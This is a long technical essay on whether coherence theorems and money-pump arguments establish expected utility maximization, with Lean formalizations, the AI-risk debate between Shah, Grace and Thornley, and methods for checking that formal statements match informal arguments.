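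Yudkowsky repeats the taxi example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and explicitly makes the general claim that failing to look like an expected utility maximizer "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

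This example rests on a theorem related to Farkas' lemma. If no positive values for the fruits fit all of a person's trades, then some combination of those trades, in suitable amounts, loses fruit of one kind and gains none of any other. But the theorem deals with fixed quantities of fruit, with no uncertainty, and its conclusion covers only the trades a person accepts, not the ones they refuse.

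Thornley went through the theorems that alignment authors usually cite and found that none of them establishes the combined claim:

| Theorem | Conclusion | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have an expected-utility representation | Not about dominated strategies |
| Savage | The same, with the probabilities also derived from preferences | Not about dominated strategies |
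| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation of preferences that satisfy certain axioms | Not about dominated strategies |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Not about dominated strategies or preferences |
| Dutch book | Credences that break the probability axioms allow a sure loss | Restricts credences, not preferences |
| Complete class | Undominated rules are Bayes rules | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

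The first three are representation theorems. According to the primer *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), the first is surprising because a single number per outcome is enough to encode preferences over uncountably many lotteries. The primer counts representation theorems as coherence theorems only in a loose sense.

### Two replies to Thornley

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that theorems always have hypotheses, and gave a small coherence theorem of his own. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid. Suppose no round trip has a positive total. Then an agent that would pay to move from x to y and from y to z must demand payment to move from z back to x, because otherwise an exploiter could make money from the round trip.

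With finitely many worlds, one can extend this to a utility function. Let u(x) be the largest total the agent would pay along any route from a fixed starting world to x. A largest total exists because looping back to a world already visited never adds to the total. Going to x and then on to y is one route to y, so u(y) ≥ u(x) + A(x, y). The agent therefore never pays more for a move than the move adds to u.

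Avoiding exploitation is a weaker condition than maximizing utility, even in this simple setting. An agent that demands a dollar for every move, in either direction, can't lose money on a round trip. But it isn't maximizing any utility function measured in dollars, because a maximizer that wanted a dollar to move from x to y would pay up to a dollar to move back.

Thornley accepted Shah's result as a theorem but noted that it does not establish expected utility maximization. Shah agreed that no theorem derives this from the absence of dominated strategies alone, and thought it odd to reserve the name "coherence theorem" for one that did.

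Another commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by combining three results. The first is a money pump that exploits cyclic preferences. The second covers preferential gaps. An agent with a gap between two goods has no reason to object to swapping them, so the exploiter swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. The third, the complete-class theorem, is meant to complete the argument for expected utility maximization.

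Thornley answered that the first step establishes only acyclicity, and that an agent can avoid the second by never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down. A third problem is that even if both pumps worked, they would give only a ranking of outcomes, and the complete-class theorem needs numerical losses. In Demski's example, three actions are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds, and tossing a coin between the last two dominates the first. If we replace each 10 with 2.5, every ranking within a world stays the same, but the coin toss is now worth only 1.75 in each world and no longer dominates the first action. Getting numbers from a ranking also requires the agent's preferences over gambles to satisfy independence and continuity, neither of which the commenter mentions.

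### The chain as a list of dependencies

The most promising route goes from dominated strategies to the four axioms, and from there to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

| Step | Argument | Further hypotheses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Precaution Money Pump | The principle of precaution | Disputed |
| Transitivity | Upfront Money Pump, with lotteries to create strict cycles | Completeness, backward induction, small enough prices, dominance for gambles | Short formal proof for strict cycles |
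| Independence | A pump with a coin toss | Backward induction and small enough prices; completeness and transitivity for some violations | Short formal proof for strict reversals |
| Continuity | Something close to a pump | The axiom itself, in effect | False as a claim about finite trees |
| Expected utility | Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Finitely many outcomes | Machine-checked in Isabelle |

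### The last step in Isabelle and Lean

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, provide the Isabelle version, which they first published in 2018. The set of outcomes is finite and not empty, and the agent compares all probability distributions over it. Their theorem is that a utility function whose expected value represents the agent's preferences exists if and only if three conditions hold:

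- The preference relation is reflexive, transitive and total.
- For every weight α above 0 and up to 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.
- If p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

The proof starts with a best and a worst outcome, which exist because the preferences are complete and transitive and there are finitely many outcomes. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each prospect and some gamble between these two. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the prospect's utility. Independence makes this number unique and ensures that the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts.

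The second condition is stronger than what the money pumps are meant to establish. Independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* covers only strict preference. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a mixture containing X to the same mixture with Y in its place. The Isabelle condition also covers indifference, so joining the two results in a proof assistant requires a further lemma, which uses continuity.

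Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and an orange, but prefers the orange when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Suppose it also likes peaches better than either. Then it prefers the apple to the orange if there is any chance of getting a peach instead of the apple. By strict independence, adding that chance also makes the apple mixture better than the orange mixture, however small the chance is. But without it the apple mixture is worse, and continuity rules out such a jump. If the agent likes nothing better than the two fruits, the same argument works with something it likes less. If it likes nothing better or less, it is indifferent between all prospects and there is nothing to prove.

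*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean version, also for finitely many outcomes. Its order and independence axioms are standard, but its continuity axiom is too strong. The axiom requires that whenever p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse.

The problem appears when q is p itself. The axiom then requires some mixture of p and r to be better than p, although r is worse than p. Li's own Claim 5.1, which follows from independence, is that p is better than every such mixture. The contradiction takes only a few lines of Lean:

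```lean
theorem no_strict_preference {L : Type*} (R : L → L → Prop)
    (mix : L → L → ℝ → L) (rfl' : ∀ p, R p p)
    (continuity : ∀ p q r, R p q → R q r → ¬ R r p →
      ∃ α, 0 < α ∧ α < 1 ∧ ¬ R q (mix p r α))
    (claim51 : ∀ p r α, R p r → ¬ R r p → 0 < α → α < 1 →
      R p (mix p r α))
    (p r : L) (h : R p r) : R r p := by
  by_contra h'
  obtain ⟨α, h0, h1, hα⟩ := continuity p p r (rfl' p) h h'
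  exact hα (claim51 p r α h h' h0 h1)
```

So only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries satisfy the axioms as printed. The theorem is true of these agents because a constant utility function represents their preferences. Li reports checking that preferences based on expected utility satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence. Checking continuity would have exposed the mistake. The paper's sample agent satisfies the axioms because it is a placeholder that answers "yes" to every comparison, which makes it indifferent between all lotteries.

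As a small repair, the axiom should require p to be strictly better than q and q strictly better than r, and the proof should separately treat the cases where q is exactly as good as p or r. Without this repair, only the Isabelle theorem matches the textbook result.

### A pump for independence

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* contains a money pump based on the Allais paradox, with the same pattern of preferences as Rabinowicz's example about resolute choice. The agent prefers a certain $1 million (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B). But when a coin toss first decides whether it gets to play, it prefers B (now a 45% chance of $5 million) to A (now a 50% chance of $1 million).

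A switch is set to A. Before the coin toss, the agent pays a penny to move it to B. If the toss lets the agent play, it pays another penny to move the switch back. The agent loses one or two cents compared with leaving the switch alone.

An agent with foresight leaves the switch at A because it knows it would pay to switch back. But like Rabinowicz's sophisticated agent, it will pay to restrict its later choice. Suppose that before the toss, the bookmaker offers to lock the switch at B for a dollar, and if the agent declines, lets it choose freely after the toss. The agent pays, although it could have had the same chance of $5 million for free by declining and then choosing B.

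Using `Tree` and `backward` from the section on decision trees, the calculation is:

```lean
theorem independence_pumped {Z : Type} (pref : Z → Z → Bool)
    (mix : ℚ → Z → Z → Z) (p : ℚ) (hp : 0 < p ∧ p < 1)
    (x y z w' : Z) (hxy : pref x y) (hw : pref w' (mix p x z)) :
    backward pref mix (.choice (.outcome w')
      (.chance p hp (.choice (.outcome x) (.outcome y)) (.outcome z)))
      = some w' := by
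  simp [backward, hxy, hw]
```

Here x is A, y is B, z is getting nothing, and w' is a souring of `mix p y z`. A complete theorem would add the hypotheses that w' is such a souring and that the agent prefers `mix p y z` to w', since without them the result isn't a loss. The agent makes no more choices after paying, so, as in the Upfront Money Pump, it only needs to trust its future rationality at points it can reach by choosing rationally.

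An agent can also violate independence without reversing its preference. Suppose it prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. It would still prefer X to Y if X were slightly soured. But the mixture containing the soured X is worse than the original and so, by transitivity, worse than the mixture containing Y. The preference is now reversed, so the pump works again. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the mixtures, souring X may leave the gap in place. The argument for independence therefore needs completeness to exclude gaps and transitivity to deal with indifference.

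### Why continuity has no proper pump

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers "compelling" money pumps for the other three axioms, but its argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument".

An agent that always minimizes its chance of dying and uses money only to break ties shows why nobody can do better for finite trees. It prefers $100 to getting nothing, and getting nothing to death, but it also prefers getting nothing to any gamble between $100 and death, however small the chance of death. It therefore violates continuity, though it satisfies the other three axioms.

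A finite tree contains finitely many plans. Suppose that whenever two of them differ in the chance of death, they differ by at least one in a million, and that no two differ by more than $1,000 in expected money. Then an expected utility maximizer that values its life at more than $1 billion ranks the plans the same way the first agent does. Nobody can pump that maximizer, so nobody can pump the first agent in this tree either. The same argument works for any finite tree, though the required value of life depends on the tree.

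The combined claim is therefore false as stated, even for agents with complete preferences. A correct version either assumes continuity or has a weaker conclusion. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that agents who satisfy the other three axioms have a ranked list of utilities, each used only to break ties in the ones before it.

The exception hardly matters for predicting behaviour, because in any single finite problem such an agent acts like an ordinary maximizer. *Revealed Rationality* points out that, in tests of AI models, continuity conditions impose no constraint on a finite collection of options, so no finite test can detect a violation.

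### Hypotheses the steps share

The most disputed step, completeness, comes first because the arguments for transitivity and independence both depend on it. Someone who rejects the principle of precaution therefore loses the argument for completeness and the later arguments too, except for the pumps against strict cycles and strict reversals. Those pumps don't need completeness, but they do need backward induction, and therefore Decision-Tree Separability, so a resolute agent avoids them.

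The lottery argument for transitivity, used on the coffee drinker with the sweet tooth, assumes dominance for gambles, which says that an agent prefers a gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the others. Dominance has to stay on the list as a separate hypothesis, because deriving it from independence would make the argument circular. The derivation would change the prize in one event at a time, and combining the separate changes into one comparison requires transitivity.

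Replacing the last three steps with the complete-class theorem wouldn't shorten the list, because the theorem's loss function already assumes what those steps are meant to establish.

### When any behaviour maximizes utility

Shah and others have raised a different objection, that the combined claim can be too easy to satisfy. If an outcome may include everything that has happened, any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes the function that is 1 for histories in which it always twitches and 0 for all others. In Lean:

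```lean
theorem anything_maximizes {S A : Type*} (choice : S → A) :
    ∃ u : S × A → ℝ, ∀ s a, a ≠ choice s → u (s, a) < u (s, choice s) := by
  classical
  refine ⟨fun h => if h.2 = choice h.1 then 1 else 0, fun s a ha => ?_⟩
  simp [ha]
```

`choice` is an arbitrary rule for picking an action in each situation, and an outcome is a situation together with an action. No outcome appears in two situations, so no two choices can conflict. The professor with the three contracts therefore also maximizes a utility function on these outcomes, even while paying the dean.

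This doesn't make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem trivial, since its axioms apply to preferences between all lotteries, including ones the agent never faces. But anyone who wants to draw conclusions from an agent's behaviour has to restrict what counts as an outcome or which utility functions are allowed.

Afriat's theorem, which *Revealed Rationality* proposes as a test for AI models, does the second. The data are purchases at different prices. Suppose a model buys four apples when apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and four oranges when the prices are reversed. It has spent $16 on fruit it could have bought for $8 by swapping the two purchases. A constant utility function would fit these or any other choices, so Afriat's theorem excludes it by requiring that every bundle have a slightly better one nearby. A utility function that meets this requirement fits the data if and only if the purchases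 contain no pattern of this kind, including longer cycles. The theorem still treats every purchase as evidence of a preference, so it does not allow for preferential gaps.

John Wentworth and David Lorell restrict outcomes instead, in what they call a toy coherence theorem. An agent moves between states, its actions have predictable effects, and only the state at the end matters. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case. One way to state it is:

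```lean
theorem toy_coherence {S F : Type*} (reach : S → F → Prop) (result : S → F) :
    (∃ v : F → ℝ, (∀ s f, reach s f → v f ≤ v (result s)) ∧
      ∃ a b, v a ≠ v b) ↔
    ∃ a b, ¬ Relation.ReflTransGen
      (fun x y => ∃ s, result s = x ∧ reach s y) a b := by
  sorry
```

Here `s` is a state at a particular time, `reach s f` means that the agent can still get from `s` to the final state f, and `result s` is the final state its policy leads to from `s`. For the policy to be optimal, x must be at least as valuable as y whenever the policy leads to x from a state where y was also reachable. If chains of such comparisons lead from every final state to every other, all the values must be equal. Otherwise there are final states a and b with no chain from a to b. In that case, the policy is optimal if b and every final state with a chain to b have value 1 and the rest have value 0, so the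 values need not all be equal.

Suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. Whichever room it starts in, it ends up there when it could have reached either of the others. It can therefore only be maximizing a value that is the same for all three rooms.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a robot with preferential gaps between the rooms could behave in exactly this way and never end up anywhere it likes less than an alternative. The theorem shows only that a policy isn't maximizing. Showing that it is also wasteful would require a final state that includes something the robot wants more of, such as battery charge. If the final state included a full record of the past, the theorem would no longer exclude any policy.

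### What follows for AI systems

Shah concludes that one can't argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone. The theorems don't require a system to have preferences about the world, so one also has to argue that AI systems will be goal-directed. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but that they don't come from coherence.

Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied that coherence arguments still describe a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that is inconsistent in pursuing what it wants gets less of it, so the system and the people who build it both have a reason to make it more consistent. The triviality objection doesn't affect this argument, because such a system would be trying to get more of what it already wants, not looking for a strange utility function that fits its past behaviour.

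Grace's argument is convincing for cycles, which cause losses for anyone who cares about the outcomes. It is weaker for preferential gaps, because an agent can avoid the losses without closing the gaps. Thornley accepts that the most powerful agents people can build may well be close to expected utility maximizers. He rejects the narrower prediction that a powerful agent that is not one at first will probably become one because of these theorems.

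Two studies of large language models fit Grace's prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, though some of the goals that emerged were unappealing. A 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, cited in *Revealed Rationality*, found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but far fewer when the models reasoned more before answering. Neither study shows that the threat of exploitation makes models more coherent, since training on human text or for accuracy could have the same effect.

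## Checking that a formal statement matches the argument

As of late 2026, the proof is seldom the hard part. In Garg's library, a language model wrote well over 100,000 lines of Lean for each of two papers, and Lean checked every line. Coherence arguments need much less, and the Lean proofs of the money pumps above are at most three lines long. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement describes the agents in the original argument. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) write in *SemantEq* that the better provers become, the more depends on getting the statement right.

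Checking this match is especially hard for coherence arguments because no library has standard definitions of an offer, a choice rule or a money pump. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that building the definitions and supporting theory is the main work in fields the libraries don't yet cover.

### A flawed theorem

The following money-pump theorem is made up and contains several mistakes:

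```lean
structure Trader (Z : Type) where
  prefers : Z → Z → Prop
  trades : Z → Z → Prop
  charge : Z → Z
  irrefl : ∀ x, ¬ prefers x x
  worse : ∀ x, prefers x (charge x)
  margin : ∀ x y, prefers x y → prefers (charge x) y
  accepts : ∀ x y, prefers y x → trades x y

theorem pumped {Z : Type} (t : Trader Z) (a b c : Z)
    (hab : t.prefers a b) (hbc : t.prefers b c) (hca : t.prefers c a) :
    t.trades a c ∧ t.trades c b ∧ t.trades b (t.charge a) :=
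  ⟨t.accepts a c hca, t.accepts c b hbc, t.accepts b _ (t.margin a b hab)⟩
```

`trades x y` means that the agent would give up x for y, and `charge x` is x minus a dollar. In words, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will swap A for C, C for B, and B for A minus a dollar. The four conditions in the structure all sound reasonable: the agent doesn't prefer a thing to itself, losing a dollar is bad, the agent would pay a dollar to get something it prefers, and it makes the trades it prefers.

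Six checks can find the mistakes:

| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Exhibit an agent that satisfies every hypothesis | The theorem is about nobody |
| Drop each hypothesis and look for a counterexample | A redundant hypothesis, or a conclusion that leaves something out |
| Look for the conclusion inside the definitions | The theorem assumes what it should prove |
| List the axioms | An unfinished proof, or an assumption made outside the statement |
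| Have the statement written separately from the proof | A statement that somebody changed to make the proof easier |
| Have a specialist compare it with the source | A correct theorem about something else |

### Examples and counterexamples

`pumped` fails the first check. `margin` requires every preference to survive a one-dollar charge. But one of the trader's preferences is for having a thing over having it minus a dollar. Applied to that preference, `margin` implies that the trader prefers the thing minus a dollar to itself, which `irrefl` forbids:

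```lean
theorem no_trader {Z : Type} (t : Trader Z) (x : Z) : False :=
  t.irrefl (t.charge x) (t.margin x (t.charge x) (t.worse x))
```

If there is even one outcome, no `Trader` exists. Replacing `margin` with the one preference the argument needs, for A minus a dollar over B, fixes this. A suitable agent then exists, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at any price, and prefers the cheaper of two otherwise identical contracts.

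Careful authors make this kind of mistake too. The vacuous theorem in Coelho's finance library was about option prices in a model with n time steps, and it assumed that the model was arbitrage-free for every n. When n = 0, the length of a step is T/0, which Lean defines as 0, so the assumption fails. The corrected version requires at least one step, and the library now includes a proof that its assumption holds when the interest rate is small enough relative to the volatility.

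A simple example can also expose an assumption that is too strong. In their development of Wakker's utility theorem, Li, Tsetlin and Wang at first required the difference in utility between two fixed reference points to equal every prescribed number. The mistake showed up in a model where each option has two numerical attributes and its utility is their sum. The difference between fixed points has only one value, so they let the reference points vary.

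The second check is to delete the hypotheses one at a time and see whether the proof still works. The proof of `pumped` works without `irrefl` and `worse`. That is suspicious, because `worse` makes the last trade a loss. Without it, the theorem also covers an agent with the same circular preferences that enjoys giving money away, and so prefers A minus a dollar to the A it started with. The conclusion therefore has to state that the agent prefers A to what it ends up with. Lean warns about unused hypotheses in a theorem's statement, but not about unused fields of a structure.

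If the proof fails without a hypothesis, a counterexample shows that the theorem needs it. The main theorem of Li, Tsetlin and Wang assumes a form of double cancellation, a condition on options with several attributes. In the simplest case, if (a, q) is as good as (b, p), and (b, r) is as good as (c, q), then (a, r) must be as good as (c, p). They machine-checked an example with three attributes in which the ranking of each attribute doesn't depend on the other two, but double cancellation fails, so that kind of independence doesn't imply the condition. They also proved that the condition holds whenever an option's utility is the sum of its attributes' utilities. Since the theorem is meant to produce utilities of this form, assuming the condition excludes no agent that the theorem should cover.

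### Conclusions inside definitions

Each of the three parts of the conclusion of `pumped` is an instance of `accepts`. Someone who reads only the theorem doesn't see that `accepts` is assumed, because it is a field of `Trader`. It is also the wrong assumption, because an agent that makes every trade it prefers is myopic. The professor with foresight prefers B to C but declines to swap C for B in the Standard Money Pump. The professor is therefore not a `Trader`, even after the repair to `margin`, so the theorem doesn't cover the agents that the debate is about.

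Coelho labels the results in the finance library to make such assumptions visible. There are 766 full proofs, 18 entries that each restate a theorem from another library, and 20 reduced cores, which prove less than their names suggest. In eleven of the reduced cores, including the general form of Girsanov's theorem on changing probability measures, the textbook conclusion is a field of a structure that the theorem assumes, so the proof just reads it off. An automatic test rejects any entry labeled "full" that assumes such a structure. Another test requires the description of every reduced core to include what it does not derive. Coelho had earlier described reduced cores as results with an added hypothesis or an assumed step, but withdrew that description because some of them prove less than it implied.

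### Axioms and a separate statement

The command `#print axioms pumped` reports no axioms, whereas most of Mathlib depends on at least one. The command would catch an unfinished proof, but it does not show whether the fields of `Trader` match the argument. The check is still worth automating, because later changes to a library can introduce gaps. Coelho's library stores the expected report for 1,111 theorems and definitions, and the build fails if any of them starts to depend on `sorry` or a new axiom. This is a real risk because one of the packages the library builds on contains unfinished proofs.

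The fifth check matters most when one person or model writes both the statement and the proof, and can change the statement to make the proof work. Trying to fix Lean's error messages can also change a statement's meaning, even when there is nothing to prove. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate textbook statements into Lean with and without these messages. The share of translations that Lean accepted was 49 percentage points higher with the messages. Nearly half of the additional accepted translations failed a test of whether they still meant the same as the original.

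The comparator tool keeps the statement fixed by checking proofs against a separate file that contains it. In *formal-mathfin*, the file `Challenge.lean` states the theorem on coherent risk measures using only Mathlib, so a reader can check it without knowing the library's other 158,000 lines. The file also states that at least one coherent risk measure exists, which guards against a vacuous theorem. `Solution.lean` proves both claims from the library. The library measures losses and the challenge does not, so the solution has to convert between opposite sign conventions.

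For a money pump, the challenge file would define the offers, the choice rule and the agent's final holdings. Someone who isn't writing the proof should write this file from the source text, because they would have no reason to add `accepts`.

### Comparing the statement with the source

Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge file is right, so somebody has to compare it with the source. In Garg's workflow, every paper has a `PaperInterface.lean` file that contains only the paper's definitions and theorem statements. A model without access to the paper translates them back into ordinary mathematics, and a second model compares the result with the original. A web page shows the versions side by side, and a person can record a verdict. By June, people had partly reviewed only one paper. The second model had marked every statement in it as a match, but the human reviewers marked two as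 uncertain.

The reviewer needs to know both Lean and the subject. Garg gives the example of Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning while making decisions, and admits that even the project's author can't easily tell whether the Lean definition is right. The reviewer also needs to read more than the short interface file, because a theorem about convexity, for instance, depends on a definition of convexity elsewhere in the library.

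A specialist who compared `pumped` with Gustafsson's text would find two more omissions. Gustafsson's agent knows in advance which offers are coming, but the theorem doesn't represent this knowledge. The theorem also leaves out the sequence of offers, since its conclusion only lists three trades that the agent would make.

Some mismatches come from conventions that neither the informal nor the formal statement mentions. Zhang and colleagues describe a textbook claim that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version, which looks like a literal translation, is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

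Subtraction can cause a similar error in formalizing Dutch books. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts translation errors into 28 categories, one of which covers cases such as 3 − 5, which equals 0 for natural numbers in Lean. If prices and payouts were stored as natural numbers of cents, no bet could have a negative payoff, and it would be easy to prove that nobody can suffer a sure loss.

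Extra hypotheses are also easy to misjudge, because they weaken a theorem but can make it seem more rigorous. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) gives its model judges a special rule for this case. The source itself may be wrong, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) treats as a separate category. For example, a faithful translation of the M-Phi post's claim about weak losses would be false.

The check should also cover the prose that describes the result. In their abstract, Li, Tsetlin and Wang present a simple model as one that satisfies the other axioms but violates double cancellation. But utilities are additive in that model, so by their own theorem it satisfies double cancellation. Their Lean result about the model proves only that it lacks a sufficiently fine grid of outcomes. Their three-attribute example does violate double cancellation, but it supports a narrower claim than the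 one in the abstract.

### The repaired theorem

One way to repair `pumped` is to keep the myopic agent and be open about it:

```lean
def hold {Z : Type} (prefers : Z → Z → Bool) (offers : List Z) (start : Z) : Z :=
  offers.foldl (fun x y => if prefers y x then y else x) start

theorem myopic_pumped {Z : Type} (prefers : Z → Z → Bool) (a a' b c : Z)
    (hca : prefers c a) (hbc : prefers b c) (hab : prefers a' b)
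    (haa : prefers a a') :
    hold prefers [c, b, a'] a = a' ∧ prefers a a' := by
  simp [hold, hca, hbc, hab, haa]
```

`hold` goes through a list of offers and swaps whenever the agent prefers the offer to what it has. The choice rule is now a definition that anyone can read, and the conclusion is about what the agent ends up with. The agent pays for `a`, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

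Four outcomes in a circle, each preferred to the next, satisfy the hypotheses. Every hypothesis is also necessary, because any three of them fit an ordinary ranking, and an agent with that ranking ends up with its favourite outcome. Without the preference for C over A, for instance, the agent could rank A first, then A⁻, B and C, and would refuse all three offers. For agents with foresight, `backward` has to replace `hold` and the offers have to change, which leads to the theorem `cycle_pumped` in the section on transitive preferences.

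### How well models judge faithfulness

Few specialists read Lean, so it would help if language models could do some of the comparing. They do well on short textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if Lean accepted it and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 cases, the rule's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. The reviewers confirmed 96% of the rule's acceptances but only about 80% of its rejections.

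Newer models are now better at translating than GPT-5.2 is at judging translations. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of them. That review process misses about one error in six.

Longer statements are much harder. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models from earlier that year on 178 problems at postgraduate level or above. The models had to write both the statement and the proof. Lean accepted 61.8% of the best system's answers, but only 11.2% had the intended meaning. A panel of three models approved just 9% of the translations that experts considered correct, and most of the translations it approved were wrong. For undergraduate problems, the panel approved 89% of the correct translations.

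Finding every mistake is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) marks the individual defects in 460 translations. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations, but it found all the defects in only 34.3% of the flawed translations, and in 4.5% of those with more than one. `pumped` has at least four, so a model that finds one of them gives little assurance that it has found the rest. Asking again may not help much. On average, the eight models in the study failed to find nearly two thirds of the defects in any of three attempts.

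Models also tend to fill in missing context without mentioning it. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from some items, so the translation's faithfulness depended on how the source was read. Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of cases. When the text allowed only one reading, Astra judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. A model used for this check therefore needs the source's definitions and conventions along with the theorem.

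Specialized checkers don't yet solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88 out of 1 on verdicts. It corrected 73% of the errors, but another model had deliberately inserted those errors. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) reports scores of 0.73 on verdicts and 0.34 overall in a public challenge based on the same categories. *MathAtlas* (2026) found that a checker with strong results on two benchmarks was notably less accurate on a third. These tests mostly use pure mathematics, so results for decision theory could be worse.

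Human translations aren't a reliable standard of comparison either. Min and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that corrected 118 of the 371 formal statements in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark.

Two people can also formalize the argument independently and compare their statements. A Lean proof that the statements are equivalent is uninformative if both already have proofs, because any two proved statements imply each other. For example, "5 is prime" is provably equivalent to "√2 is irrational", and `pumped` to `cycle_pumped`. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore accept an equivalence proof only if it turns one statement into the other by limited steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. With a language model writing the proofs, their program accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and up to 81% of 407 equivalent ones.

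Han and colleagues' method for scoring translations is easier to adapt to coherence arguments. For each problem, they prepared a set of simpler theorems that a correct statement must imply and that together imply it. Their scores agreed with expert judgments in 98.8% of cases. For the Dutch book theorem, one could start by deriving from the formal statement that credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day allow a sure loss, and that 0.6 and 0.4 do not. A money-pump theorem should likewise imply that the professor pays the dean $20. Two or three such cases won't show that the whole theorem is stated correctly, but they are quick to write and catch some bad mistakes. `pumped` would fail immediately, because applying it requires constructing a `Trader`.
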